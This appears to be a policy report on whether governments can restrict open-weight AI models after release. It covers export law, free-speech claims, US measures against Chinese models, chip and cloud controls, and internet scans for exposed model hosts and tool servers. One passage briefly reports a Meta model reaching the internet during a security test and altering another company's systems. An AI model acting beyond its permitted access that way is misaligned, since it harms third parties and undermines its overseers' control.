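The US government used export law to switch off Fable 5, but that law mostly does not apply to weights that are already public. It exempts "published" technology and software, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, for example on an open website. The exemption protects the ordinary exchange of science and spares the government from trying to control something that foreigners can already download.

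The Biden administration kept to this approach when it wrote the first export control on model weights in January 2025. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the website LessWrong (not the paper by Gomes), explains that the rule applied to the weights of the most advanced closed models but not to published weights. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since there was little point in guarding them. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

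The exemption is only a regulation, so Commerce could narrow it. It did so in 2020 for computer files used to make guns, and those files can stay under export control even when somebody posts them online. A similar exception for weights would require an American developer to get a licence before publishing, because anyone abroad could download the files. Just Security, an online journal of law and security, published the objection that developers would have to check who their users are, which would end open access, and that the control would do little about misuse inside the United States. The control would also not cover a Chinese model that somebody in Germany downloads from a Chinese website, because nothing leaves the United States.

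### Are weights speech?

A developer could also argue that the US Constitution protects its right to publish. In the 1990s, the government treated encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it, including by posting its source code online. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued. In 1999, a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court then withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, which means the ruling is not a binding precedent. Before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules, which largely gave Bernstein what he wanted. In 2000, another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

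Whether this reasoning extends to weights is disputed. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, collects arguments on both sides. The Abundance Institute, a think tank, told the agency that weights communicate information to a computer, as object code does, and that people who publish them have a protected interest in doing so. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who thought the June order legally plausible, had argued that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights.

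The government's case depends largely on whether people use weights to communicate with one another. Nobody reads a model's billions of numbers the way programmers read and learn from each other's source code. This seems to favour the government, although some researchers study weights closely and would lose something if they could not share them.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks the question is unsettled but wants any licensing system for weights to include First Amendment protections anyway. In older film censorship cases, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic offered neither, so a similar letter forbidding a developer to publish weights might be easier to challenge in court.

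### Why the government held back in 2024

NTIA considered several restrictions, including a ban on wide distribution, export controls and a requirement to release models in stages. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government build its ability to monitor the risks and act later if necessary.

Two arguments against restrictions were that investment and talent might move abroad and that the risks would remain if other countries kept publishing weights. A rule could also miss harmful models if it set the wrong threshold. For example, the image generators that people use to make sexual images of children had far fewer than the 10 billion parameters at which a model counted as "dual-use" (able to serve both civilian and dangerous ends).

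Two years later, waiting is harder to defend because open models are now much more capable and therefore more worrying. But restrictions at home would also achieve less, because many of the best open models come from China, where an American ban on publication would not apply.

### Washington and the Chinese models

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, so anyone in Italy with suitable hardware could still run the model without sending data to China.

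The US government faced the same problem on a larger scale in July 2026, when American companies were adopting cheap Chinese models and Moonshot was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3. On 20 July, Axios reported that officials were looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the options as regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings. The Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply with controlled technology.

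The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Chinese developers of stealing from American models. *微软等25家机构联名公开信支持开放权重AI模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that he wanted to pursue sanctions and additions to the Entity List, and to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

The US Entity List mainly restricts what Americans supply to a listed laboratory, and somebody who downloads a free file supplies nothing. ChinaTechNews therefore seems to overstate the list's reach when it writes that an entry would effectively block American access to a laboratory's technology. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu, now called Z.AI, in January 2025, but Americans still took up the company's GLM-5.2 after its release in June 2026. Huxiu's *美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 spread faster than any other model tracked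 that year by Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and AI applications.

Two industry letters opposed a ban. The first, from 179 start-ups and dated 22 July, said that almost half of the start-ups surveyed had built products directly on Chinese open-weight models and that many would close if the government banned them, according to Huxiu. Judging by that share, a ban would probably affect many law-abiding users, though the companies had an obvious interest in making these claims.

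The second letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared two days later with 25 signatories. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 the next day, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Anthropic is not on the list. The letter does not mention China, and it concedes that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed models also creates risks. Many of the signatories sell the chips, cloud services or software that people use to run open models, so they would profit from wider use.

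The government has not banned the models since. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that by mid-October it had made no new Entity List entries in response to the accusations of copying and had not restricted ordinary commercial use. The White House's review framework left out open models, as Axios had reported. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the omission partly to the industry campaign.

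Congress has concentrated on what the government itself uses. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models, or software built on them, and require them to remove any they already have. Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would set similar rules for the Defense Department. It names ten developers and covers their models as well as any made by fine-tuning, merging or copying them. Neither bill was law when Zhou wrote.

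The rule on derived models would be hard to apply. A contractor might sell a military base pump-scheduling software without knowing which model the contractor's supplier had started from. Casper and colleagues note that an open-weight model often passes through many hands, in several countries, before it reaches a user.

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report finding that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. Its recommendations include building an American alternative and finding out which models organisations are running.

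The government and American companies have put pressure on Chinese developers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes a new Commerce rule and efforts by American AI companies to stop Chinese developers from training on American models' answers. According to Zhou, Anthropic says its measures have cut the amount of reasoning that others can extract from Claude by 90 to 99 percent, and it has banned tens of thousands of accounts. If these measures work, the next Chinese model may come later or be weaker, but they don't affect Kimi K3, whose weights have been public since 27 July.

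Even a complete ban on Chinese models would not stop companies from connecting other models to critical tools. A water company that had to give up Kimi K3 could download an American open-weight model, such as Beam, which Reflection AI published in October, and connect it to the same pump.

### Would a ban stop only the law-abiding?

The usual objection to a ban is that criminals and foreign armies would ignore it. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad "would simply download" the weights.

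Gomes goes further and argues that restrictions can make matters worse. He expects people who lose legal access and have no supervised alternative to move to places where nobody can check what they are doing. He cites, among other evidence, a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. Using a chatbot at work without permission is very different from secretly connecting a model to a pump, but the survey suggests that some of a utility's staff might break a ban even if its managers obeyed it.

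Another risk is that a ban on American open models would mainly help Chinese ones. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that users would switch to Chinese models if the United States shut down its own work on open weights.

MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models, but he wants the government to test them and ban those that fail. He answers the objection that some people would ignore a ban by pointing out that people say the same about gun control, and that governments outlaw copyright infringement and child pornography even though some people break those laws. Bad actors would still need a website such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company such as Amazon to run them, and an American ban can apply to both. A banned model would go underground, and ordinary companies would not want to look for it there.

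He is probably right about ordinary companies. A utility that wants to save some electricity is unlikely to get its software from a criminal forum. But he exaggerates how much bad actors depend on American companies. Alibaba publishes its weights on ModelScope, a Chinese website, as well as on Hugging Face. Cloud companies matter most for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs far more hardware than most people own, while Qwen3.8-27B is about a hundredth the size and can run on a good desktop computer.

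Guns are also a poor comparison, because somebody has to manufacture each one, whereas copying a file costs almost nothing. Copyright is a closer comparison. Takedown requests and lawsuits have made most businesses pay for their software, but anybody who wants a pirated film can still find one. Child abuse images are a more worrying example. Most countries have severe penalties for them, yet Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic ones.

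So the evidence supports MacCarthy if the aim is to influence ordinary companies, and Peng if it is to stop capable criminals. MacCarthy accepts that offshore companies are a gap in his plan and wants the United States to close it by cooperating with China. That might work for a model both governments considered dangerous, but China has little reason to help keep its own companies' ordinary models off the American market.

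### Where export controls can still work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. It argues that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints", meaning places that people cannot easily avoid.

For a model from an American company, the government can intervene most effectively with the developer, before it publishes the weights. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, whose hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. The government could try to stop or postpone such a release with a single letter, though it would face the legal doubts about published technology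 and free speech.

Once a model's weights are public, a government has to control other things, most obviously chips and cloud services. US export rules also restrict what Americans may do for certain foreign customers, including military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. An American engineer who helped such an agency connect a model to a weapon could need a licence for the work, even if anyone could download the weights for free. The agency could still use its own engineers, but it would lose some expert help.

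### What a ban could achieve

A ban on published weights cannot stop everyone. The people a government fears most are the least likely to obey it, and each of them needs only one copy of the weights and a computer that can run the model.

A ban could stop most law-abiding operators from using the model. A water company would not risk its licence to use a forbidden model, and its software suppliers would stop offering one. However, a ban would also take the model away from start-ups and researchers who use it for harmless work. If the government is worried about AI controlling water pumps, it would do better to forbid utilities to connect any model to their equipment without approval, wherever it came from. Utilities that would obey a ban would also obey this rule, and everyone else could keep using the weights.

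A ban could achieve more delay if it starts before the weights are published. If a government stops a developer from publishing, it gains the time until somebody else publishes an equally capable model. A ban after publication gains much less, because a model keeps working without updates. In 2024, the US Commerce Department barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States or sending updates to American customers. Antivirus software soon becomes less useful without updates, but a model that can run a pump today will still be able to run it in five years.

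A ban could make connections harder to detect and undo. A water company has little to lose by telling a regulator that it runs a legal model, but it has a strong reason to hide an illegal one. Bessent's idea of compulsory disclosure is better suited to finding and undoing connections. If utilities had to report which models they run and what they have connected them to, a regulator would at least know which utilities to call when somebody found a dangerous flaw. Some utilities would fail to report, and the regulator would need another way to find models running on those companies' own computers.

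## Could control of chips and clouds limit who runs a released model?

A downloaded model still needs a computer to run on, so a government that cannot recall the weights of Kimi K3 might try to control the chips, either by restricting who can buy them or by making cloud companies check who rents them. This could partly work for the largest models, which need expensive equipment, but not for small ones that run on a laptop. Even with a large model, it is much easier to control who trains it than who runs it.

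### How much hardware a model needs

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett writes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, while a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. A developer trains a model by putting a huge amount of text through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights. A computer running the finished model mainly has to hold those weights in memory and calculate with them.

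A simple rule gives the memory that the weights take up:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The parameters are the individual numbers in the weights. Users can round them to fewer bits each (a byte is 8 bits), which saves memory but usually makes the model slightly worse.

A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs 8 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 billion bytes, or about 4 gigabytes (GB). An ordinary laptop has that much memory. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each needs about 1 terabyte (1,000 GB), which is more than any single GPU holds. The B300, one of Nvidia's most powerful, has 288 GB. Four of them would hold the weights with little room to spare, so in practice someone running the model would want a small cluster of perhaps eight.

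| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Weights at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 8 billion | 4 GB | 8 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 27 GB |
| A very large model | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 1 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 2.8 TB |

These figures are minimums, because a model in use also needs memory for the text it is working on. That amount grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once.

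Hardware controls therefore can't limit who runs small models. If the water company bought a desktop computer to run Qwen3.8-27B, the shop would have no reason to ask what it was for. Gomes points out that free programs already let people run compressed models at home, where cloud companies can't monitor their use.

A company can rent the hardware for Kimi K3 at a modest price. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a rate of $7.19 an hour for a B300 in late November. At that rate, eight B300s would cost about $58 an hour, or $460 for an eight-hour night of pump control. But the rental leaves a contract and payment records that a government can trace.

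Someone who can tolerate slow responses may not need GPUs. Gomes cites tests in which GPUs ran DeepSeek models about 12 times as fast as ordinary processors on average. The slower speed would annoy chatbot users, but it would be fast enough to control a pump that changes speed every half hour. An ordinary server with enough memory might be sufficient, and governments monitor sales of ordinary servers much less closely than sales of GPUs.

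### Why running a model is harder to restrict than training one

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt the development of more powerful AI. In his paper, he considers whether they could still do so if they decided to in a few years. He imagines an international agreement that bans training AI with more than a set amount of computing power. Governments would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would make the limit easier to evade.

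He lists fifteen developments that could ruin such a plan and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Losing track of existing chips is "difficult" to reverse, since inspectors could in principle still find them. He rates five "almost impossible" to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, meaning one that could cause a catastrophe itself, help people build a model that could, or do either after modification.

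His main reason is that weights are easy to copy and hard to account for. The weights of the top open models take up around 1 TB, which fits on a disk anyone can buy. If a developer had shared a dangerous model with only a few partners, the authorities might stop it from spreading further, but they could hardly prove that nobody had kept another copy. Deleting an unreleased model is not much easier to verify, because training leaves copies on many chips and saves many earlier versions. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

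Once copies of a model have spread, a government that wants to limit who runs it has to control the computers that could run it. A training ban has to cover only large clusters, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. A ban on running a dangerous model would also have to cover every small cluster with enough memory. Inspectors would then need to detect forbidden work on those machines or check that they ran only approved models. Barnett concludes that never training the model would be far cheaper.

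The ratings are his judgement, but the argument about copies is convincing, and the LLaMA leak supports it. The argument's conclusion is less useful to a government worried about pumps. A model that can run a pump already exists and is far from catastrophically dangerous, so Barnett's agreement would let people keep using it. If governments would struggle to stop people running a model that might kill millions, they are unlikely to build the same controls to protect a water tank.

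He recommends limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from large clouds instead. This would help with ordinary models too, because the chips would stay in a few places that a government could inspect. It would not suit a utility that wants to keep its plant data on site, and it would not restrict models small enough to run on a desktop computer.

### The American rule on remote access

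Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS's advisory opinions on the cloud left rented computing power outside the export rules. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese developer chips that would have needed a licence to be shipped to Beijing.

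The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026 with a rule set out in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is very likely, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by not asking.

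The rule also requires a data centre's owner or operator to get a licence if the centre takes on a large Chinese customer after it already has its chips. Data centres that already had such customers must get one within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face restrictions on future supplies. BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, and it requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers.

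BIS added a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk that someone will divert them. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. At the same time, BIS formally removed the Biden-era export category for model weights, which it had never enforced.

By regulating the chips, BIS avoided much of the argument over whether Anthropic "exports" a model when a customer in Frankfurt uses it. Sending a chip to Malaysia is plainly an export. The law is less clear for chips that were already there, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the bureau's statements about earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

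The threshold is the most important detail for released models. Morrison Foerster gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip power in American export rules, added up across a data centre or several linked ones. That equals roughly 760 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, at about 15,800 units each. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold, but still far more than the eight B300s that could run a copy of Kimi K3.

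BIS says it wants to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models. The rule may make it harder for a Chinese company to serve millions of users from a data centre abroad, since that takes many chips. It will not stop the same company from renting a few chips to run one copy, even for a dangerous purpose. It also does not apply to a German utility or an American criminal, who can rent chips as before.

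### The effect on Moonshot

The rule is more likely to delay new Chinese models than to keep anyone from using the existing ones. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas suppliers. The Business Times, citing people familiar with the company, reported that Moonshot expects the usual six months between major releases to become a year or longer if it loses overseas computing entirely.

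This anonymous account of what Moonshot expects was published a week after the rule took effect, and it describes the worst case. Moonshot might get licences, or find enough computing power in China. Its rival Z.AI was already behind schedule with GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, before the rule. One source blamed that delay partly on American developers' success in stopping others from training on their models' answers. The rule could push the launch into 2027.

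Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which builds on a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If so, a chip shortage may encourage developers to make models that need less hardware, and these would be harder to control once released.

Moonshot may have obtained advanced chips despite earlier restrictions. In July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused the company of acquiring servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) states this as fact in its headline but relies on Kratsios's statement. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

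Nvidia had begun to limit rentals before the rule came out. In *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Downing (2026) reported a 51 percent non-Chinese quota for Nvidia's cloud partners abroad and a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s. That price suggests the controls are making chips scarcer for Chinese developers. Chips may become easier for non-Chinese customers to rent. Asian data centres have started looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and the rental price of a B300 fell 7 percent in the weeks to late November. It is too early to say whether the rule caused the fall, but cheaper rentals would make Kimi K3 cheaper for those customers to run.

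### Could a chip report where it is?

All of these controls depend on knowing where the chips are. BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after export, according to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who is cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The article also cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

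The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that shows whether anyone has diverted them. The most discussed option is ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 30 milliseconds to reply to a server there, and its owner could only make the reply slower.

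Estimates of the cost of location verification have become more cautious. In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that setting up a software system and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". It favours pings backed by physical inspections, and predicts that they would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the method's significant shortcomings have received too little attention.

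The chip industry objects more strongly. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course track the chips. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. The company's main worry may be commercial. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes its fear that foreign customers will stop trusting chips that send data to the US government.

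Others think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee passed in March lets Commerce choose periodic inspections instead of pings. Owners who knew when inspectors were coming could move chips beforehand. That version also gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but the bill's text supports both points. The bill was not yet law in early December, when the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence package, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported.

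Even a perfect location check would not identify the model on the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, reassures people about privacy by saying that the software would not show anyone what models a chip trains or what data it processes. This also means that a government worried about AI being connected to water pumps could confirm that a water company's GPUs were still in Ohio, but not which model they were running.

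More ambitious proposals would have chips enforce rules. Gomes describes a design called FlexHEG, which puts a second processor in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip to check how people use the AI chip. He suggests starting with three rules, under which chips would log large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines, and check in periodically with an authority. The second rule could limit who runs a large model, unless its weights were already on older chips without the extra processor. Those older chips will keep working for years. Gomes also says that his rules would not restrict how people deploy models.

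Industrial control systems are particularly hard to regulate this way because operators often keep them off the internet for safety. Gomes proposes that their chips hold a licence that works offline, and that the chips slow down or stop if the licence expires without being renewed. This would give a regulator some power over an isolated plant. But if a water company depended on the model, a missed renewal could also leave its pumps without a controller.

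### What a cloud knows about its customer

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between checking where chips are, who uses them, and what they are used for. Cloud companies can help most with checking who uses them. One widely discussed proposal would require them to establish a customer's identity before renting out AI chips, as banks do before opening an account. The November rule already requires something similar of data centres, but mainly to find large Chinese customers.

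To control who runs a released model, the checks would have to cover small customers as well. A customer renting eight GPUs looks like thousands of start-ups and university laboratories, so a cloud provider would have to check them all. That costs money and delays honest customers, and a dishonest one can use a front company. Even large customers can be hard to identify, because a data centre's direct customer may not be the company that uses the chips. According to The Business Times, The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre on behalf of Alibaba.

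Customers can also go abroad. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, according to figures Gomes cites, which gives its government great influence over anyone who needs tens of thousands of chips. But a 2024 survey found GPUs for rent in 30 countries, and someone who needs only eight GPUs has plenty of choice. Gomes thinks more customers would stay if governments combined monitored clouds with subsidised access, though some would still leave because of the monitoring.

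Suppose the checks work, and a cloud provider knows that its customer is the water company. The company rents eight GPUs, installs Kimi K3 and sends it tank readings every half hour. The provider can see the company's name, the number of chips and how busy they are. It does not normally read the data customers process on its machines, and many customers would leave if it did. Some also pay for confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide the data even from the provider's staff.

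Even if a cloud provider read the text going in and out of a model, it might not learn whether the model was connected to critical equipment, because, like the host of a closed model, it could not tell a real pump from a simulated one. Knowing that the customer is a water company is a useful hint, but the company might be using the model only to answer letters.

The cloud provider becomes more useful if a regulator finds out about the pump some other way. The regulator could order the provider to close the account, and the rented copy of Kimi K3 would stop the same day. The company could then install a smaller model on a desktop computer in the pumping station, where no cloud provider could switch it off.

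## Can governments see which tools AI systems are connected to?

If a water company runs a model on a desktop computer in its pumping station, a regulator can still order it to disconnect the model from the pumps. But the regulator has to know about the connection first, and the only evidence of it may be inside the station.

Researchers can count many of the tools published for AI agents and many of the internet-accessible computers that run open-weight models. These counts reveal very few connections between AI systems and critical tools, because a published tool may have no users and a computer running a model may have nothing dangerous attached. To find out what a particular utility or bank has connected to AI systems, a government mostly has to require the company to answer questions, which is easiest with companies it already regulates.

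### Counting the tools that developers publish

The UK's AISI searched GitHub for projects described as MCP servers with at least one star (a user's bookmark), and added the servers listed in the Smithery registry. This produced 73,338 candidates. AISI removed duplicates and unstarred projects, then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check the rest. This left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools, all published between November 2024 and February 2026.

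The model then sorted the tools by whether they only read information (like a database query), reason about it (like a calculator) or act (for example, by sending an email or steering a drone). Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each sorted 100 items without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with it 81 percent of the time.

Tools that act rose to 65 percent of use by the end of the period, from 27 percent according to the abstract of AISI's paper or 24 percent according to a figure caption in AISI's blog post.

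However, AISI estimated use from downloads, which show that somebody installed a server but not that an agent ever called it. It had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and it counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. On one of the two download sites, 13 servers accounted for 79 percent of downloads, so misclassifying a single popular server could shift the result. If each published tool is counted once, regardless of downloads, only 36 percent of them take actions.

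General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer, rose from 41 to 50 percent of downloads. This makes the count less useful to a regulator. A tool for sending cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but an agent can use a browser tool to open a recipe or the page on which an engineer sets pump speeds, and the tool's listing is the same either way. AISI expects tool counts to reveal less about particular industries if this trend continues. It also warns that the method will stop working if agents build their own tools as needed. Agents already help people write tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026.

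The method works better for payments, because the purpose of a payment tool is usually clear from its description. According to AISI's blog post, the number of servers that can make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later. The paper, which covers one more month, reports 1,578. AISI is working with the Bank of England on this, so that financial authorities can notice a trend early and decide which companies to question. Published tools can give several months' warning. For example, an unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT.

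AISI placed only 19 servers, with 199 tools, in its category for managing energy sources and power systems. This low number is weak evidence that power grids are free of AI agents, because a utility that had connected agents to its equipment would have little reason to publish the code.

*Automation’s Early Footprint* (2026), by the Canadian AI company Cohere, has the same gap. It reports 696,291 tools on 123,069 public servers, collected from seven directories in May 2026. That is about four times as many tools as AISI found, but most of the difference may come from search methods, since AISI used fewer directories and excluded projects without a star. Cohere says that its data omit the servers companies build for their own systems, and that they measure what developers have made available, not what anyone uses.

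Cohere also tested whether each tool could carry out a whole work task from a standard American list of occupations, and only 2.6 percent passed. This result is useful for studying jobs but is a poor measure of danger. A tool that opens a valve could flood a street yet fail Cohere's test, because opening the valve may be only one small step in an engineer's task.

### Scanning for computers that run models

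A different approach is to look for the models. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on your own computer. It normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, and anyone who scans for it can then find it.

*Silent Brothers* describes a 293-day scan by SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, and Censys, a company that maps the internet. The scan found 175,108 computers, or hosts, running Ollama in 130 countries. Just over 30 percent were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026). About 36 percent of the hosts appeared only once, while about 23,000 persistent hosts accounted for most of the activity. About 48 percent of all hosts advertised support for tool use.

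SentinelLABS treats that 48 percent as a sign that people are building models into larger systems that run code and operate other software. This may be true of many hosts, but the tool-use label does not show that any tool is attached, let alone a critical one. The scan covered the software that runs the model, but not the operator's own program that used the output. A host with that label might have been controlling a pump or might have belonged to a student whose chosen model happened to support tools.

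The total also overstates the number of hosts on any one day. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scanned for the program almost daily for a year and found 152,137 internet addresses in all, but only about 13,000 on an average day. Half the addresses were visible for five days or fewer. The most common model had 135 million parameters, about a 200th as many as Qwen3.8-27B, which suggests that many of these hosts were experiments.

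A scan that finds a worrying host may not show who is responsible for it. SentinelLABS could not attribute 16 to 19 percent of hosts to a type of network, depending on the method. For the others, the network usually leads to an internet provider or a cloud company, and the government then needs that company to identify its customer. It can order a company in its own country to do that, but has to ask for help with one abroad.

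Xu and colleagues found that ten hosting companies carried 47 percent of all observations, and recommend that these companies look for exposed hosts and warn their customers. That would probably work better than a government writing to each owner, since many addresses would be out of use before the letter arrived. Even so, many owners might not act on a warning. Xu and colleagues followed groups of addresses that ran versions of Ollama with known security flaws, and at most 2.9 percent of any group installed a fixed version and stayed at the same address. However, between 30 and 65 percent had disappeared by the end, and some of their owners may have fixed the problem and moved.

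### Scanning for the tools

Scanning for running MCP servers comes closer to finding a connection than counting published code does. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 servers on 28 April 2026, four days after the company began looking, and over 21,000 by 6 May. Judging by the names of their tools, 687 offered control of a computer system, 74 dealt with smart homes and other connected devices, and 9 processed payments.

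The last number is much smaller than the 1,578 payment servers that AISI found in public code. AISI and Censys sorted servers differently, but the gap probably also reflects where people run them. Many MCP servers run on the same computer as the agent, and Padilla (2026, *Exposed by Design*) notes that nobody can reach those from a remote network. A company with a payment server on the internet would also normally require a login, which would stop Censys from listing its tools. So the scan mostly finds servers whose owners were careless or had nothing to protect.

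Censys never ran any of the tools, so it does not know which ones worked. One server appeared to offer a company's production database and a set of passwords for other services, but Censys thinks it was a decoy or a test. Someone would have to send a command to a server that offered pump control to be sure it worked, and that would change the pump's speed if the pump was real.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers, 41 percent of which let anyone use their tools without a login. Most of the open servers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, left open by mistake, with more than 5,000 records of names, addresses and phone numbers. Scans can therefore find real private systems, but only by luck. Scan results also go out of date quickly.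 In July 2026, Padilla rechecked 464 confirmed servers after about three days and found that 41.6 percent had disappeared.

A government could scan the internet for the critical equipment itself, but it would have similar trouble finding the owner. eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* reports that about 70 percent of the industrial control systems visible on the internet are on consumer and mobile networks. A pump controller on a mobile network looks like any other device connected through the phone company. The scan would show that the controller was reachable, but not whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent was sending it commands.

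None of these methods can find a private MCP server behind a company's firewall, connecting code that an engineer wrote in-house, or a model on a computer with no internet connection. A competent utility would choose these arrangements for security, and a criminal or a foreign army would choose them too. The scans can even miss hosts that are open to everyone. Xu and colleagues checked only Ollama's usual port (a numbered entry point on a computer), but Censys' *Ollama Drama*, an earlier and smaller count, found over 25 percent of hosts on a different port.

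### Making operators report

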